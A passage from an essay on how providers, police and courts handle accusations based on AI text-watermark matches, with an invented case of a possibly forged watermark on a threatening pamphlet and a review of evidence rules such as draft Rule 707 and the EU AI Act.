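The accuser should secure the records before telling the accused about the match, because a guilty person could delete evidence. Keeping the match secret after that is harder to defend. Criminal Legal News' *Digital parallel construction* describes how police may write in a report only that they identified a suspect after "subsequent investigation", so the defence doesn't know there is a match to challenge. The ACLU of Ohio makes a similar complaint about a murder investigation in Cleveland. A facial recognition search returned several people, and police allegedly applied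 for a warrant to search one man's home without telling the judge about the software.

Notice should be in writing and include a case number. When the investigator phoned Dillon, the call sounded so odd that he contacted two police departments, including the investigator's own, and both told him it was probably a hoax or a scam. The complaint says the case file contains no record of the call, so only the investigator had heard Dillon's answer to the accusation.

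People accused on the basis of a match need the disputed item, the score, the threshold, the software version and the measured error rates, including the forgery rate. The detector's owner has a good reason to withhold a watermark key, because disclosing it would help forgers, but the accused can still do a lot to challenge the match without it.

An independent tester can repeat the test with the key under a confidentiality agreement, preferably on a batch of texts without knowing which one is in dispute. This costs money, and few people are qualified to do it. Repeating the test can expose a bug or a mislabelled file, but a good forgery will match again, so the tester should also look for signs of forgery, for example with the test Gloaguen and colleagues designed for text.

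The usual reason not to wait is danger, and a man who tries to lure children is dangerous. But the police phoned Dillon in December 2023 and arrested him the following August, so they had eight months to check. When the danger is real, a platform can hide a post or block new messages without closing the account, and police can ask someone to come in for an interview. Each measure should have an end date, because even these do harm if they drag on. Someone who sells through a suspended account, for example, loses income every day.

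### An invented case: the threatening pamphlet

In this invented case, an AI provider hides each user's account number in a watermark in the text its model writes, and changes the watermark keys on the first of every month. On 12 May, someone posts a 20,000-token pamphlet (about 15,000 words) that threatens local officials. The watermark runs through the whole pamphlet, fits April's key and carries the account number of a user called Ana. Ana says she didn't write the pamphlet.

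| Record | Would support the accusation | Would support Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Responses stored for her account | April responses that contain the threats | No similar responses, or the same text without the threats |
| Tokens generated in April | 20,000 or more | 9,000 |
| Logins | Her usual phone at her usual hours | An unknown device, just after a password reset |
| Use of the watermark key | Only the normal servers used it | An employee ran the marking software by hand with her number |
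| Drafts sent to the detector before 12 May | Scores that fall from draft to draft | Scores that rise from draft to draft |
| Events mentioned in marked passages | Nothing later than April | A surprise resignation on 6 May |

The token count is useful because it doesn't require the provider to keep anyone's conversations. If the account generated only 9,000 tokens under April's key, at least 11,000 of the 20,000 marked tokens came from somewhere else. An invoice the provider emailed to Ana on 1 May would be better evidence than its internal records, because the provider can't change the copy in her inbox.

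The resignation is an anachronism, like the one that showed Olympic Destroyer's header had been copied. The provider had stopped using April's key by 6 May, so its software couldn't have marked a passage about that day's news. A later edit by hand could explain a few words about the resignation, but not several marked pages.

Drafts sent to the detector need more careful reading, because someone forging a watermark wants the score to go up, while someone trying to remove one wants it to go down. Neither a rising nor a falling score shows who sent the drafts, although the detector's logs might.

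If the stored responses contain the whole pamphlet, generated over three evenings from Ana's usual phone, the provider can conclude that her account produced it. This doesn't show that she typed the requests, since someone else in the house may use the phone, but it is good reason to suspend the account while she explains. If the login came from an unknown device after a password reset, the watermark is genuine and the likely culprit is whoever took over the account. If the token count is 9,000 and the invoice matches, more than half of the pamphlet is forged.

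Now suppose nobody complains until 20 June, and the provider deletes responses after 30 days. The account generated 60,000 tokens in April, all from familiar devices. Nobody sent drafts to the detector, and the key records look normal. But Ana publishes a newsletter that she writes with the model, so for a year anyone could have collected samples of her watermark. A guilty Ana and a competent forger would both leave these records, so the right answer is "undetermined".

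The provider can still act on that answer. It should take down the pamphlet, because threats break the rules whoever wrote them. It should keep Ana's account open and record "undetermined" in her file, with the reasons, in case new evidence turns up. If the provider has already given her name to the police, it should tell them the result.

Some guilty users will benefit from this. A careful one might wait until the provider has deleted the logs before posting. Keeping logs longer would help but would reduce everyone's privacy, so a sensible compromise is to delete conversations early and keep token counts for longer. Treating a user's third or fourth undetermined case as proof would be a mistake, because someone who can forge Ana's watermark once can do it ten times with little extra work.

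### After a confirmed forgery

If the token count proves that the pamphlet is a forgery, the provider must find out how the forger did it before choosing a remedy. If the forger stole the key, the provider should replace it immediately and look for the leak. If the forger learned the pattern from Ana's newsletters, a new key helps only until the forger has enough new samples to study, so changing keys often is worthwhile. Replacing the key doesn't help against piggyback forgery.

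Withdrawing a key also affects honest users. Text doesn't carry a reliable date, so nobody can tell whether a passage marked with April's key was written in April or forged in July. The provider should keep the old key for investigations but stop penalizing anyone on the basis of a match with it alone. Nikon's customers had a similar problem when the company revoked the certificates that authenticated their genuine photographs.

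The provider should then review its past decisions, going back to the earliest date on which the attack could have worked, which may be long before anyone noticed it. Monthly keys limit the damage, because a stolen April key casts doubt only on matches with that key, while a stolen permanent key casts doubt on every match the provider has ever reported. Suppose the provider penalised 400 users over matches with April's key, 60 of them with no other evidence. It should lift those 60 penalties first and then look at the other 340, because it can't give an innocent user back the months of lost access. Some of the 60 will be guilty, and the provider can penalise them again if it finds other evidence.

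The provider also has to tell the people it accused, and everyone who heard the accusation from it, that the match may have been forged. It may want to delay this while it looks for the forger, or because its lawyers expect a claim for damages. A few days' delay to protect an investigation is reasonable, but an open-ended one leaves innocent people under penalties the provider already has reason to doubt.

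Dropping an accusation doesn't remove it from other people's records. Dillon told ABC News that it took nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record, and according to the complaint, his mugshot stayed online long after the charges were dropped. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another man wrongly arrested by Jacksonville officers, whose police report still existed after a judge ordered it expunged. Lipps's lawyer told Ratanpal that they had asked for a statement specifically saying that Lipps took no part in the fraud, but hadn't received one. A useful correction names the person, makes clear that the match was wrong, and goes to everyone who received the original report.

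### Rules on evidence and on watermarks

In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, Rule 707, for public comment. Under the draft, a party that offers a machine's output without an expert witness would have to show that the output meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. The rule isn't in force, and under the normal timetable it couldn't take effect before December 2027.

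Rule 707 would help someone like Ana if her case reached a federal trial, because she could argue that a detector with no measured forgery rate isn't reliable enough. It wouldn't have prevented the arrests of Lipps, Dillon or Osorio. The federal rules of evidence don't apply to applications for arrest warrants, and all three cases collapsed before trial.

The same rule-makers drafted a rule on evidence fabricated with generative AI, but held it back. Under the draft, a party alleging fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support the allegation. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely genuine than not. This two-step process would be a sensible way to handle claims of framing in general, because a bare claim that someone could have faked the evidence would fail at the first step. It would be fair only if the accused could get the logs and test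 results they need to pass that step.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to newly released systems since August 2026, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. The article doesn't mention forgery. A mark arguably isn't reliable if strangers can put it on a genuine photograph, but a provider could also read the article as requiring only that marks survive cropping and compression.

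A voluntary code of practice, which Google says it is signing, gives providers more detail. Its first draft, from December 2025, covered deliberate attacks on marks as well as ordinary editing. That is a step towards resisting forgery, but an accused user still has to ask how often forgeries pass a company's detector, even if the company has signed the code.
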